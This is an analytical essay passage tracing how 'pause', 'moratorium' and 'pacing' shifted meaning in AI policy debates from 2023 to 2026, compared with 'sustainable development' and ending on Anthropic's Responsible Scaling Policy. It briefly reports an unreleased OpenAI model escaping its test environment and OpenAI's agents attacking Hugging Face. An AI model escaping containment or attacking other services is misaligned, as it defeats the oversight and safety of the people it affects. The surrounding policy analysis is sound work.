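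Some readers were still unsure what Manheim meant. One objected that he was mixing up large language models, which a pause would presumably stop, with specialised models such as those for designing chemicals, which it presumably wouldn't. After Manheim replied, the reader said they had been confused because they hadn't understood what his pause would cover. Another reader said that when their friends talk about a government-enforced pause, they usually mean a limit on the computing power used to train language models.

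After the debate, in a passage that Alexander quotes, Manheim wrote that his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought many opponents had opposed something other than what supporters wanted to propose. Belrose's list partly supports him. Five of her ten dangers arise only because some countries stay outside the pause. Illegal laboratories would use computers in those countries, the least cautious researchers would move there, and governments there would try to leap ahead. Relations between the two groups of countries would turn hostile, and the outsiders' progress would set a deadline for ending the pause. These are strong objections to a pause by a few countries, but Manheim had proposed an agreement among many. Belrose also warned that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, which does apply to his plan. He set the limit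 by size, so a company could build a smaller, more efficient model.

Belrose could reply that some countries will always stay out. She thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would need some degree of global tyranny, whereas Manheim thought that most treaties do some good even when they fall short. They would still disagree about this even if they agreed on every definition. This fits Manheim's other conclusion, for which he credits Belrose, that the "vast majority" of the differences were about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. He thought most of the others were open to evidence that particular systems were safe, which he found heartening because there would continue to be new evidence.

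Both conclusions are one participant's impressions of a small group. Its members had all come to the debate worried about the same danger, so values might divide the general public more. In his opening essay, Manheim reported widespread agreement that current systems would stay in use, but he learned during the debate that a "non-trivial group" wanted to go back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons. Opponents who attacked a rollback were therefore attacking something that some pause supporters did want.

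### A moratorium on laws and a prohibition on superintelligence

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that newspapers called the "AI moratorium". It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most of their own laws on AI. Its supporters wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his objection that the attempt to block state laws came without any federal legislation to replace them.

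"Moratorium" kept its usual meaning of a suspension here, but the bill would have suspended the enforcement of laws. The phrase "AI moratorium" doesn't specify what would be suspended. In the strategy lists of 2024 and 2025, a moratorium was the strictest option for controlling AI, whereas in Congress it was the option with the fewest controls. Someone who wanted to halt the training of frontier models would have had good reason to campaign against the "AI moratorium" of 2025, and anyone searching newspaper headlines would probably count that person as an opponent of moratoriums.

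The Future of Life Institute published a second demand in October 2025, a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it is a pause without a fixed end, much like MIRI's Halt, although the statement does not use the word "pause".

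The statement is stricter than the 2023 letter about how long the restriction lasts, but looser about what it restricts. A company could support it and keep training models far beyond GPT-4, at least until somebody decided they were getting close to superintelligence. The statement does not specify who would decide that or who would enforce the prohibition. Calling it "stronger" or "weaker" than the letter would hide these differences, as those words do for versions of the precautionary principle.

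### From "pause" to "pacing"

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a means to slow or pause AI development. People can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause yet, a distinction MIRI's team had already made when it separated the Off Switch from the Halt. In July, employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request but used the verb "pace". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

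The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, soon defined pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Under this definition, a ten-year ban on such AIs would be a very strict form of pacing.

Journalists used the old and new vocabularies side by side. In August, Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's response to an unreleased model's escape from its isolated test environment. The headline was *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, but the summary beneath it described the company as pausing frontier training efforts. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed coordinating a voluntary "safety pause" with rivals,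 and that the company was considering whether to slow down. The article calls the situation a "double-pause" because, to save computing power, OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

A day later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that made "pacing" the usual word. He gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

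Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. In the first step of his plan, each company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

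ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of international agreement he had in mind. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He expected joint testing of models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

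Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He wrote that studying the alignment of the models available then was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought the 2026 models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he added that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over China.

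Both points appear in Alexander's account of the surgical pause. Its supporters wanted to wait until models were worth studying before pausing, then spend the lead over China on alignment research. They would stop training while Amodei would only slow it, but the reasoning is nearly the same. The label changed but most of the content didn't, as when the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Someone who backed a surgical pause in 2023 could easily read Amodei's criticism of pausing and miss how much of their view he shares.

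News reports on the essay mostly kept his distinction. Berkowitz described the companies as endorsing a slower pace, and used "pause" for Senator Bernie Sanders's more drastic proposal to ban the most advanced AI. ABC News reported agreement that AI development "needs to slow down". The evidence that journalists confused pacing with a pause is stronger for reports about OpenAI than for reports about Amodei.

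### What the rival company heads accepted

Within nine hours of the essay's publication, the heads of three rival companies had endorsed it, in replies that Berkowitz lists. Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right." This surprised Berkowitz because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 open letter. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Neither reply committed a company to anything.

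*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman went further. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. He said that he would welcome federal safety standards, and that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Amodei had been more doubtful, because he thought some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

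Altman's one specific promise was about inspection, and a company can admit inspectors without slowing down. None of the three replies included a rate of progress, a date or a limit on training. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who warned that a slowdown would let China catch up, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election-season stunt.

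Whether OpenAI kept its word about evaluators also depends on which of two promises a critic has in mind, Altman's post or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of the AI companies had signed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and thought it plausible that OpenAI had met the accord's terms, but argued that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access.

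### The powers Amodei wants governments to have

Anthropic's proposals for government action became stronger during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended giving the government power to "block or deter the deployment" of any model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. Amodei's September essay relied more on coordination between companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, answers Karpf's question more clearly, because it mostly outlines legislation.

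Amodei (2026) proposed five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or firms they license, would test the models. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth was pacing the frontier itself.

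*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that government be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. The June framework mentioned only deployment. Adding training is a large change because the November power would let an agency stop a company from making a model, instead of having to wait until the model was finished.

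The speed limit is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During this period, a company could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models. A company that finished such a model on 1 March could sell access to it the next day if the model met the other rules, but with a 60-day wait it could not use the model for capabilities research until 30 April.

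According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei considered two methods for the fifth element in September. A government could limit the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, or it could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. By November he preferred the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. Parekh calls the combined powers "something close to a license to train". That slightly overstates them, because a company that needs a licence can't train a model until an agency agrees, while a company subject only to a power to block can train until the agency objects. If the agency reviewed every frontier model before training began, the difference would be small.

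In the same essay Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

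### The reply from the AI Futures Project

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project a day later, called the essay a step in the right direction. He supported the risk assessments, the testing, the embedded evaluators and the power to block training. He expected disputes over that power because no one can yet measure the risks well, but he thought it better than trusting the companies. He also liked the waiting period but wanted a longer one. He thought the best course, though, was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. Governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

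| Proposal | Who acts | What it restricts | Trigger | Duration | Who enforces | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI developers | Training above GPT-4 | None, starts at once | At least six months | Governments, if developers delay | Time to write safety protocols |
| Surgical pause, September 2023 | The leading company, alone or with others | Training of more advanced models | AI is about to become dangerous | Just under the lead over rivals | Nobody, if one company acts alone | Alignment research on the best models |
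| Manheim's moratorium, September 2023 | All countries, by law | Unreviewed systems larger than GPT-4 | The start of 2025 | Indefinite, relaxed type by type | States and an international body | To keep dangerous models from being built |
| State-law moratorium, May 2025 | US Congress | Enforcement of state AI laws | The bill becomes law | Ten years | Federal courts | To avoid a patchwork of rules |
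| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Not stated | Development of superintelligence | None, starts at once | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | To avoid loss of control and other harms |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Frontier AI companies | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified agency | To prevent runaway self-improvement |
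| Amodei's blocking power, November 2026 | Government | Release, internal use or training of a model | Unacceptable risk to the public | Not stated | Government | To protect the public |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | The company's own decision | At least six weeks | Nobody outside the company | Better security and alignment |
| AI Futures Project's pause, December 2026 | The United States first | AI research and development | None, starts as soon as possible | Until a deal, or until talks fail | Not stated | Time, and a signal to China |

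Amodei can reject a pause and still delay a training run without contradicting himself, because one company's next model is a small part of "AI development". The delay is more like the engineer's overnight pause than a treaty. His support for a power to block training is harder to reconcile with his rejection of the word "pause". If an agency refused to let any leading company train its next model until safety caught up, many people in the 2023 debate would have called the result a conditional or regulatory pause. Amodei could reply that development was continuing, since the companies could improve their safeguards and try again, but then he and they would only be disagreeing about what to call it.

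Amodei and Lifland would disagree whatever words they used. Lifland wants research to stop now, while Amodei would restrict particular models when they fail to meet a standard. Amodei also thinks that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. This is mainly a disagreement about how hard it is to align superintelligent AI, which fits Manheim's conclusion that most differences were about predictions.

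Lifland also reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown is probably enough, though he admits that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. That reading is uncertain because Amodei says little about international coordination in his second essay but restates his three-step plan, which includes coordination with China.

The AI Futures Project also used a forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay AI progress. Its estimates are medians with very wide uncertainty. If the 60-to-90-day waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The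 six-week halt to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two of Lifland's colleagues, proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. Companies would shift the rest to serving customers and to safety research, and independent auditors would verify how each company used its computers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, by a year. If these estimates are even roughly right, the label "pause" is a poor guide to a policy's effect. The six-week delay at Anthropic that Lifland calls a "pretraining pause"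 gains a few days, whereas the cap would gain a year without halting anything completely.

### "Pacing" acquires several meanings

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could change as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

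Reece writes that Amodei cares more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman care more about how much smarter than people it should get. A company could meet either kind of limit while breaking the other. It could race to OpenAI's ceiling in a month without exceeding it, or obey every one of Amodei's waiting periods and eventually build something far above the ceiling. OpenAI's limits also differ from the prohibition of October 2025, because they assume that companies will build some form of superintelligence. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed in the essay that it had paused training its most capable models in September, which Amodei's word for the policy excludes.

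Reporters and commentators nevertheless discussed both companies' ideas as "pacing". The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman went through three proposals the industry had discussed with his staff, and predicts that developers will struggle to agree on one. Two weeks before the November essays, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He expected opponents to accuse supporters of wanting things they didn't want, and supporters to claim benefits that would never appear. He prefers pacing to a pause because it lets governments speed AI up as well as slow it down. He thinks halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

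His warning about opponents is nearly the same as the one Manheim gave about "pause" three years earlier. But the AI Futures Project had already defined pacing in August as control over when AIs reach a given capability, and Amodei had described it in September as taking enough time for safeguards. A legislator who promised to "pace the frontier" in December 2026 could have meant a ban lasting years, a 60-day wait, a cap on research computing or a ceiling on intelligence.

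## Sustainable development: agreement on a word without agreement on its content

Sustainable development is the idea that people can improve their lives now without leaving later generations less able to provide for themselves. Conservation groups used the phrase in a 1980 strategy, and a United Nations commission made it famous in 1987. Redclift (2005), in *Sustainable Development (1987–2005)*, lists campaigners for equality between nations, multinational companies and local housing associations among those who have used it to justify or embellish what they do. People who want different things from sustainable development still mostly quote the same definition, whereas rival versions of the precautionary principle usually have different wordings.

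### One sentence and two qualifications

*Our Common Future* (1987), the World Commission on Environment and Development report better known as the Brundtland Report, defines sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs".

The phrase had to bridge a conflict between limiting the use of resources and helping poor countries grow. In the early 1970s *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, had projected that the world could not go on using resources as it did. But if the answer was to stop growing, poor countries would stay poor. Brundtland thought "environment" and "development" had each become easy to dismiss on their own. She wrote that "environment" suggested naivety in some political circles, and that some people took "development" to mean only "what poor nations should do to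 become richer".

The commission strongly supported growth in poor countries. It wanted income per person there to rise by at least 3% a year, which required national growth of about 5% in Asia and 6% in Africa because their populations were also growing. It calculated that a country could cut poverty from half the population to a tenth in 18 to 24 years if income per person grew by 3% a year, and in 51 to 70 years if it grew by 1%. The shorter time in each range assumes that the government redistributes a quarter of the richest fifth's extra income.

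Two qualifications follow the definition. The first gives "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor. The second is that technology and social organisation limit how far the environment can meet present and future needs. In its overview, the commission called these "not absolute limits", because people can improve technology and organisation, but it conceded in a later chapter that "ultimate limits there are". An economist who favours growth and a conservationist who opposes it can therefore both quote the report accurately to support their positions.

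Later writers often quote the sentence alone. The Open University's *Introducing environmental decision making*, Iowa State University's *Definition of Sustainable Development* and Redclift's article all do so, although the Iowa page goes on to mention malnutrition and unsafe water. This matters because the sentence doesn't mention the poor or the environment, so a rich household's wish for a second car could pass as a present need.

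The commissioners expected that "interpretations will vary", though within a shared framework. Brundtland wrote that each of them would have chosen different words if writing alone. They still signed unanimously, much as people with different aims signed the 2023 open letter on pausing AI.

### From a priority to a balance

In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro adopted the Rio Declaration and an action plan called Agenda 21. Happaerts and Bruyninckx (2014), in *Sustainable Development*, describe how the emphasis moved there to balancing or integrating environmental, economic and social goals. This changed what the term required. A city that gives overriding priority to the essential needs of the poor must connect its slums to clean water before it builds a conference centre, while a city that only has to balance three goals can build the centre first and justify it by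 the jobs it creates.

The new reading spread partly through a diagram of three overlapping circles, for economy, society and environment, with sustainable development in the middle. Connelly (2007), in *Mapping Sustainable Development as a Contested Concept*, traces the diagram to an international association of local governments in the early to mid-1990s. By the Johannesburg summit of 2002, governments were calling the three goals "interdependent and mutually reinforcing pillars", which implied that the goals didn't need ranking. Some scholars reject the image because economies can't exist without ecosystems, which existed long before them.

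Redclift sees another change after 1992, from needs to rights. In the 1980s people asked whether the poor had enough food, fuel and water, but in the 1990s they more often asked who owned things, including genetic material and ideas. Redclift links this change to the decade's market-minded economic policies. The official texts changed less than the debate. The Rio Declaration asserts a right to development, but requires countries to fulfil it in a way that meets the needs of present and future generations.

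Companies took up the phrase at the same time. More than 100 international firms put their views into a book for the Rio summit, *Changing Course*, and in the mid-1990s the British hardware chain B&Q argued that the environment was a central concern for its shareholders, staff and customers. Some firms changed their practices. For example, timber companies that met the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council could put its logo on their products. Others, according to Happaerts and Bruyninckx, used "sustainable" growth to mean growth that would secure jobs and profits over the long term, a meaning that has little to do with the environment.

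Governments usually made environment ministries, which tend to be junior departments, responsible for sustainable development. This shifted the phrase's meaning towards the environment and kept the work away from the centre of power. But Belgium, France and the Netherlands put strong social and economic goals in their national plans, and developing countries stressed schooling, health care and sanitation. Governments everywhere kept the principles that were easy to endorse, such as integrating policies, consulting the public and thinking about future generations. Happaerts and Bruyninckx report that several scholars saw many of the resulting policies as symbolic, because they displayed commitment and took an awkward issue off the agenda but solved few problems.

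The European Union, for example, prepared a sustainable development strategy for the Johannesburg summit, but the strategy received little political attention and had few links to the EU's main economic strategy. In 2010 the EU put "sustainable" in the title of a new economic strategy, Europe 2020, which was for "smart, sustainable and inclusive growth". The word now described growth rather than development.

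In September 2015 the UN's members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, with 169 targets, for 2030. The first goal is to end poverty, which restored some of the prominence the commission had given the poor. The goals apply to rich countries too, as the commission had wanted. Goal 8 includes a target of at least 7% annual economic growth in the least developed countries, while other goals are to protect the climate, oceans and forests. Governments called the goals "integrated and indivisible", and so gave no rule for choosing between them when, for example, a new coal plant would serve one and harm another.

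### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists made the disagreement more precise by asking what one generation must pass on to the next. They distinguished natural capital, such as forests, soils and fish stocks, from manufactured capital, such as machinery and roads. A country that clears forest and spends the proceeds on machinery replaces natural capital with manufactured capital.

| | Before | After | Change |
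|---|---|---|---|
| Natural capital | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Machinery | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Total | 150 | 152 | +2 |

Weak sustainability requires that total capital does not fall. The country passes, because the machinery more than makes up for the forest. Strong sustainability requires that natural capital itself does not fall, so the country fails by 10 units however much machinery it builds. The disagreement is about how well machines can substitute for forests. A sawmill can replace the income from a forest, but it won't hold soil on a hillside or shelter a rare bird.

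Both tests depend on choices that the table doesn't show. Somebody has to put a price on the forest, and if they valued the lost trees at 13 units because the trees had prevented floods, the total would fall by 1 and the country would fail the weak test as well. The strong test has the same problem if it adds all natural capital together, because a country could then make up for a lost forest with a bigger stock of fish.

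Some economists therefore argue for protecting only "critical" natural capital, the part that nothing can replace. The country would pass this test if the 10 units were ordinary timber plantation, but fail if they were the last habitat of a species. Redclift objects that measuring critical capital does not settle who owns it, or what a rich country owes the poor villagers who look after it.

The World Commission on Environment and Development combined elements of weak and strong sustainability. It allowed countries to use up oil and minerals as long as acceptable substitutes arrived before the supply ran out, which is close to weak sustainability. A strict version of strong sustainability would forbid even a small mine. But the commission also wanted countries to conserve plant and animal species, because nobody can replace them once they are extinct.

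These terms are clearer than "weak" and "strong" precaution because each has a test, but they become less clear when people broaden their meaning. Connelly shows that many writers use "strong" to mean environmental protection, social justice and public participation together, though one can occur without the others. Wildlife authorities have sometimes protected nature by unjustly forcing people off their land, and in recent years they have done so in the name of sustainable development.

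### A shared core and a map of the dispute

Some political theorists think the search for one correct definition is a mistake. Jacobs (1999), in *Sustainable development as a contested concept*, is the best-known example. According to Connelly, Jacobs thinks people share a vague core meaning, roughly the Brundtland definition, but hold rival conceptions of how to apply it. This makes sustainable development an essentially contested concept, like democracy. Arguments about its meaning are then political arguments about how societies should develop, and a definition can't settle them. Jacobs found four main disagreements: how much the subject covers, how much equality it demands, how far the public should take part, and how strictly to protect the environment.

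Connelly drew this dispute as a triangle, as an alternative to the three circles. The corners stand for economic growth, environmental protection and social justice, each pursued without regard for anything else. Every policy sits somewhere inside the triangle, depending on how much weight it gives each aim. Sustainable development is a blurred region around the centre, and people disagree about where its edge lies. Ecologists who think the needs of nature outweigh human needs are outside it, as are economists who think concern for equity and the environment gets in the way of progress.

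He applied the map to a council in northern England whose published plan balanced all the aims, but its staff did not. Two of them believed passionately in sustainable development but had different aims for it. One, an officer, insisted that the programme must remain a response to the global environmental crisis and not expand into social and economic issues. The other said the goal was to develop communities, and cared more about people learning to run projects than about any project's environmental result.

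Suppose both officers give growth a weight of 20%, but the first gives the environment 60% and justice 20%, while the second gives the environment 20% and justice 60%. They would be at the same point on a single line from weak to strong, where "strong" means giving less weight to growth, but far apart on the triangle, and they would probably spend the same grant on different things. Connelly warns that nobody can really measure such weights, and his map leaves out public participation.

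Jacobs admits that if the edge of the region on the map is arbitrary, it is hard to tell someone that they are outside it. He quotes a 2005 claim by the agricultural company Monsanto that its activities and products "positively affect agricultural sustainability". A critic who accepts Jacobs's view can call this a bad conception of sustainability, but will find it harder to call the claim false.

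### Incoherent, or only unfinished?

Connelly cites Lélé among the early critics of the phrase's vagueness, but Lélé's 1991 criticism went beyond vagueness. He granted that the phrase's breadth gave it political strength, but thought its mainstream supporters had an incomplete picture of poverty and environmental damage, and were confused about how economic growth would affect either. Growth that reduces poverty should help the environment if poverty causes most of the damage, but could make things worse if rich consumers cause most of it.

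That question is about causes, and evidence can help answer it. Jacobs's account works well for disputes about priorities, such as the one between the two council officers, but it would be a mistake to treat a wrong belief about deforestation as one more legitimate conception. The commission did discuss wasteful consumption in rich countries and unequal landownership in poor ones, so Lélé's complaint seems to fit the slogan better than the full report.

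The economist Herman Daly attacked the link with growth directly. Redclift misquotes him as calling sustainable development an oxymoron. Daly's target was sustainable *growth*, and he defended one kind of sustainable development. He argued that the economy is a physical part of an ecosystem that does not grow, so an expanding economy takes up more and more of that ecosystem and must stop, at the latest, when it has taken all of it. By development he meant getting better, and by growth he meant getting bigger, so he thought a society could develop forever without growing.

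In *Sustainable Development*, a speech to the World Bank, Daly (2002) contrasted two definitions of sustainability. The first requires that future people be at least as well off as present people, measured by their utility. The second, which Daly preferred, requires that nature remain able to supply the same "throughput", the flow of materials and energy that enters the economy as resources and leaves it as waste. He thought that people could hand on a forest to their grandchildren but could neither measure utility nor hand it on.

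His argument is convincing for physical growth but less decisive for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which measures the money value of what an economy produces. A country's GDP can rise because its software gets better. The commission relied on this when it asked for growth that used less material and energy. But if GDP grows by 3% a year and the material used per unit of GDP falls by 2%, total material use still rises by about 0.9% a year and doubles in roughly 74 years. To hold the total steady, material use per unit would have to fall by about 3% every year. Daly and the commission therefore disagree mainly about how far technology can reduce the material and energy used per unit of GDP, and a better definition of sustainable development would not settle that.

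Some environmental lawyers defend sustainable development as a framework for making decisions, and say its critics mistakenly expect a finished programme. Its central rule is that officials should consider environmental and development aims together, instead of letting one ministry build and another clean up. Supporting rules include precaution, making polluters pay, and public participation. The framework excludes some things, such as clearing a rainforest in a way that also impoverishes the people who live there. The lawyers expect practitioners to fill in the rest, field by field, much as the United States developed a detailed system for protecting wetlands decades after "wetland" began as a polite word for a swamp.

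This is a good answer to people who say the phrase means nothing, but a weaker one to those who say it cannot decide hard cases. US law has long required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects, but an agency can publish a thorough assessment of a damaging dam and then build it. The lawyers recognise this problem and want decision-makers to set real environmental and social goals as well. But they leave those goals to be chosen case by case, and the council officers disagreed about that choice. The framework works best in narrow fields. A shopper who sees "sustainable" on a packet of fish can ask whether fishing at the current rate would leave any for later generations, and a marine biologist can try to answer.

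### What the vagueness bought and what it cost

The phrase brought governments together. Happaerts and Bruyninckx report that 117 state leaders attended the 1992 summit. Countries opened treaties on climate change and biodiversity for signature there, and they agreed on a desertification treaty in 1994. The founding agreement of the World Trade Organization mentions sustainable development, and the EU's treaties make it an objective. Many countries set up advisory councils that gave environmental groups seats alongside employers and unions.

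Vague commitments sometimes became firmer. The climate treaty of 1992 aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without stating what was dangerous. Governments later turned this into warming limits of 2°C or 1.5°C. In 1992, a proposal for a specific limit might well have prevented agreement on the treaty.

Other institutions had little substance. The UN created a Commission on Sustainable Development to oversee Agenda 21, but most observers thought it never became more than a talking shop. Governments decided in 2012 to replace it, at a summit that only 79 state leaders attended. *Sustainable Development* (2020) criticizes leaders for not acting on what they said. The United Nations' *Back to Our Common Future* reports that hundreds of millions of people had escaped poverty since 1992, but that many global problems had become larger or more acute.

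The wording does not explain all of this. Rich countries provided little money, and the financial crisis of 2008 turned governments towards short-term growth. The clearer effect of the vague wording was to make failure hard to prove. A minister who promised to develop a river basin sustainably could claim success by pointing to a new factory, school or nature reserve, whereas a promise to halve the river's pollution by 2000 could be checked that year.

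### From definitions to indicators

Agenda 21 recommended indicators, which are regular measurements of progress. Goals with dates make it possible to check a claim. In 2002, for example, the members of the biodiversity treaty promised to reduce the rate of biodiversity loss significantly by 2010. In 2010 they admitted they had failed and adopted a more precise set of 20 targets for the next decade. Indicators can also reveal an imbalance that a slogan hides. Connelly notes that Britain's official figures in 2005 showed more progress on the economy and society than on the environment, although the government had promised a balance.

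But someone has to choose the indicators, and that can reopen the argument about what the term means. At the northern English council, one officer fought to include measures of unemployment and of access for disabled people, and colleagues objected that this was "not sustainable development". Happaerts and Bruyninckx also report a suspicion that indicators multiplied because many institutions found them less threatening than action.

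Combining indicators again requires choosing weights. Suppose country X scores 90 out of 100 on the economy, 90 on society and 30 on the environment, while country Y scores 60, 60 and 75. With equal weights, X wins by 70 to 65. If the environment counts double, on the grounds that the other two depend on it, the same scores put Y ahead by 67.5 to 60.

The Sustainable Development Goals have no single official score, but the choice of measure can matter even within one target. The target on using natural resources efficiently, for example, has two official indicators. Domestic material consumption is the weight of the materials a country extracts, plus its imports, minus its exports. The material footprint is the weight of all the materials extracted anywhere in the world to supply the country's consumers. If a country stops mining 100 tonnes of copper ore a year and instead imports the one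 tonne of copper that the ore yielded, its domestic material consumption falls by 99 tonnes. Its material footprint hardly changes, because a mine abroad now extracts the ore.

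## Anthropic's scaling policy: new content under an unchanged name

Anthropic owns the title Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and can replace the text under it, whereas nobody owns the phrase "sustainable development". "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable by using more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, giving each version a number and a date. Readers can therefore check what the name meant at any time without first deciding whose definition counts, as they had to with "alignment".

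### How the first version worked

Anthropic (2023) aimed version 1.0 at catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an approach borrowed from US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program was at ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

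Each level had its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model. Before anyone could use the model, including Anthropic's own staff, world-class experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, rose fourfold. A model was meant to trigger the tests at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. For example, a model that would become dangerous at 600 units should trigger them at 100. If it were tested at 99 units, it would not trigger them, but it would at the next test, at 396 units, which is still well short of 600.

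If a model triggered a test and the security measures were ready, training could continue. If they weren't, staff had to pause training and find out whether the result was a false alarm. After a false alarm, they would write better tests. If the danger was real, they could not resume training until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

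### "Pauses done right"

This was a conditional pause, like the one an anonymous researcher defended in that month's debate on pausing AI. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that such policies were "pauses done right". Version 1.0 fits that description in one respect, because it had both a trigger and a condition for resuming, which the open letter of March 2023 lacked.

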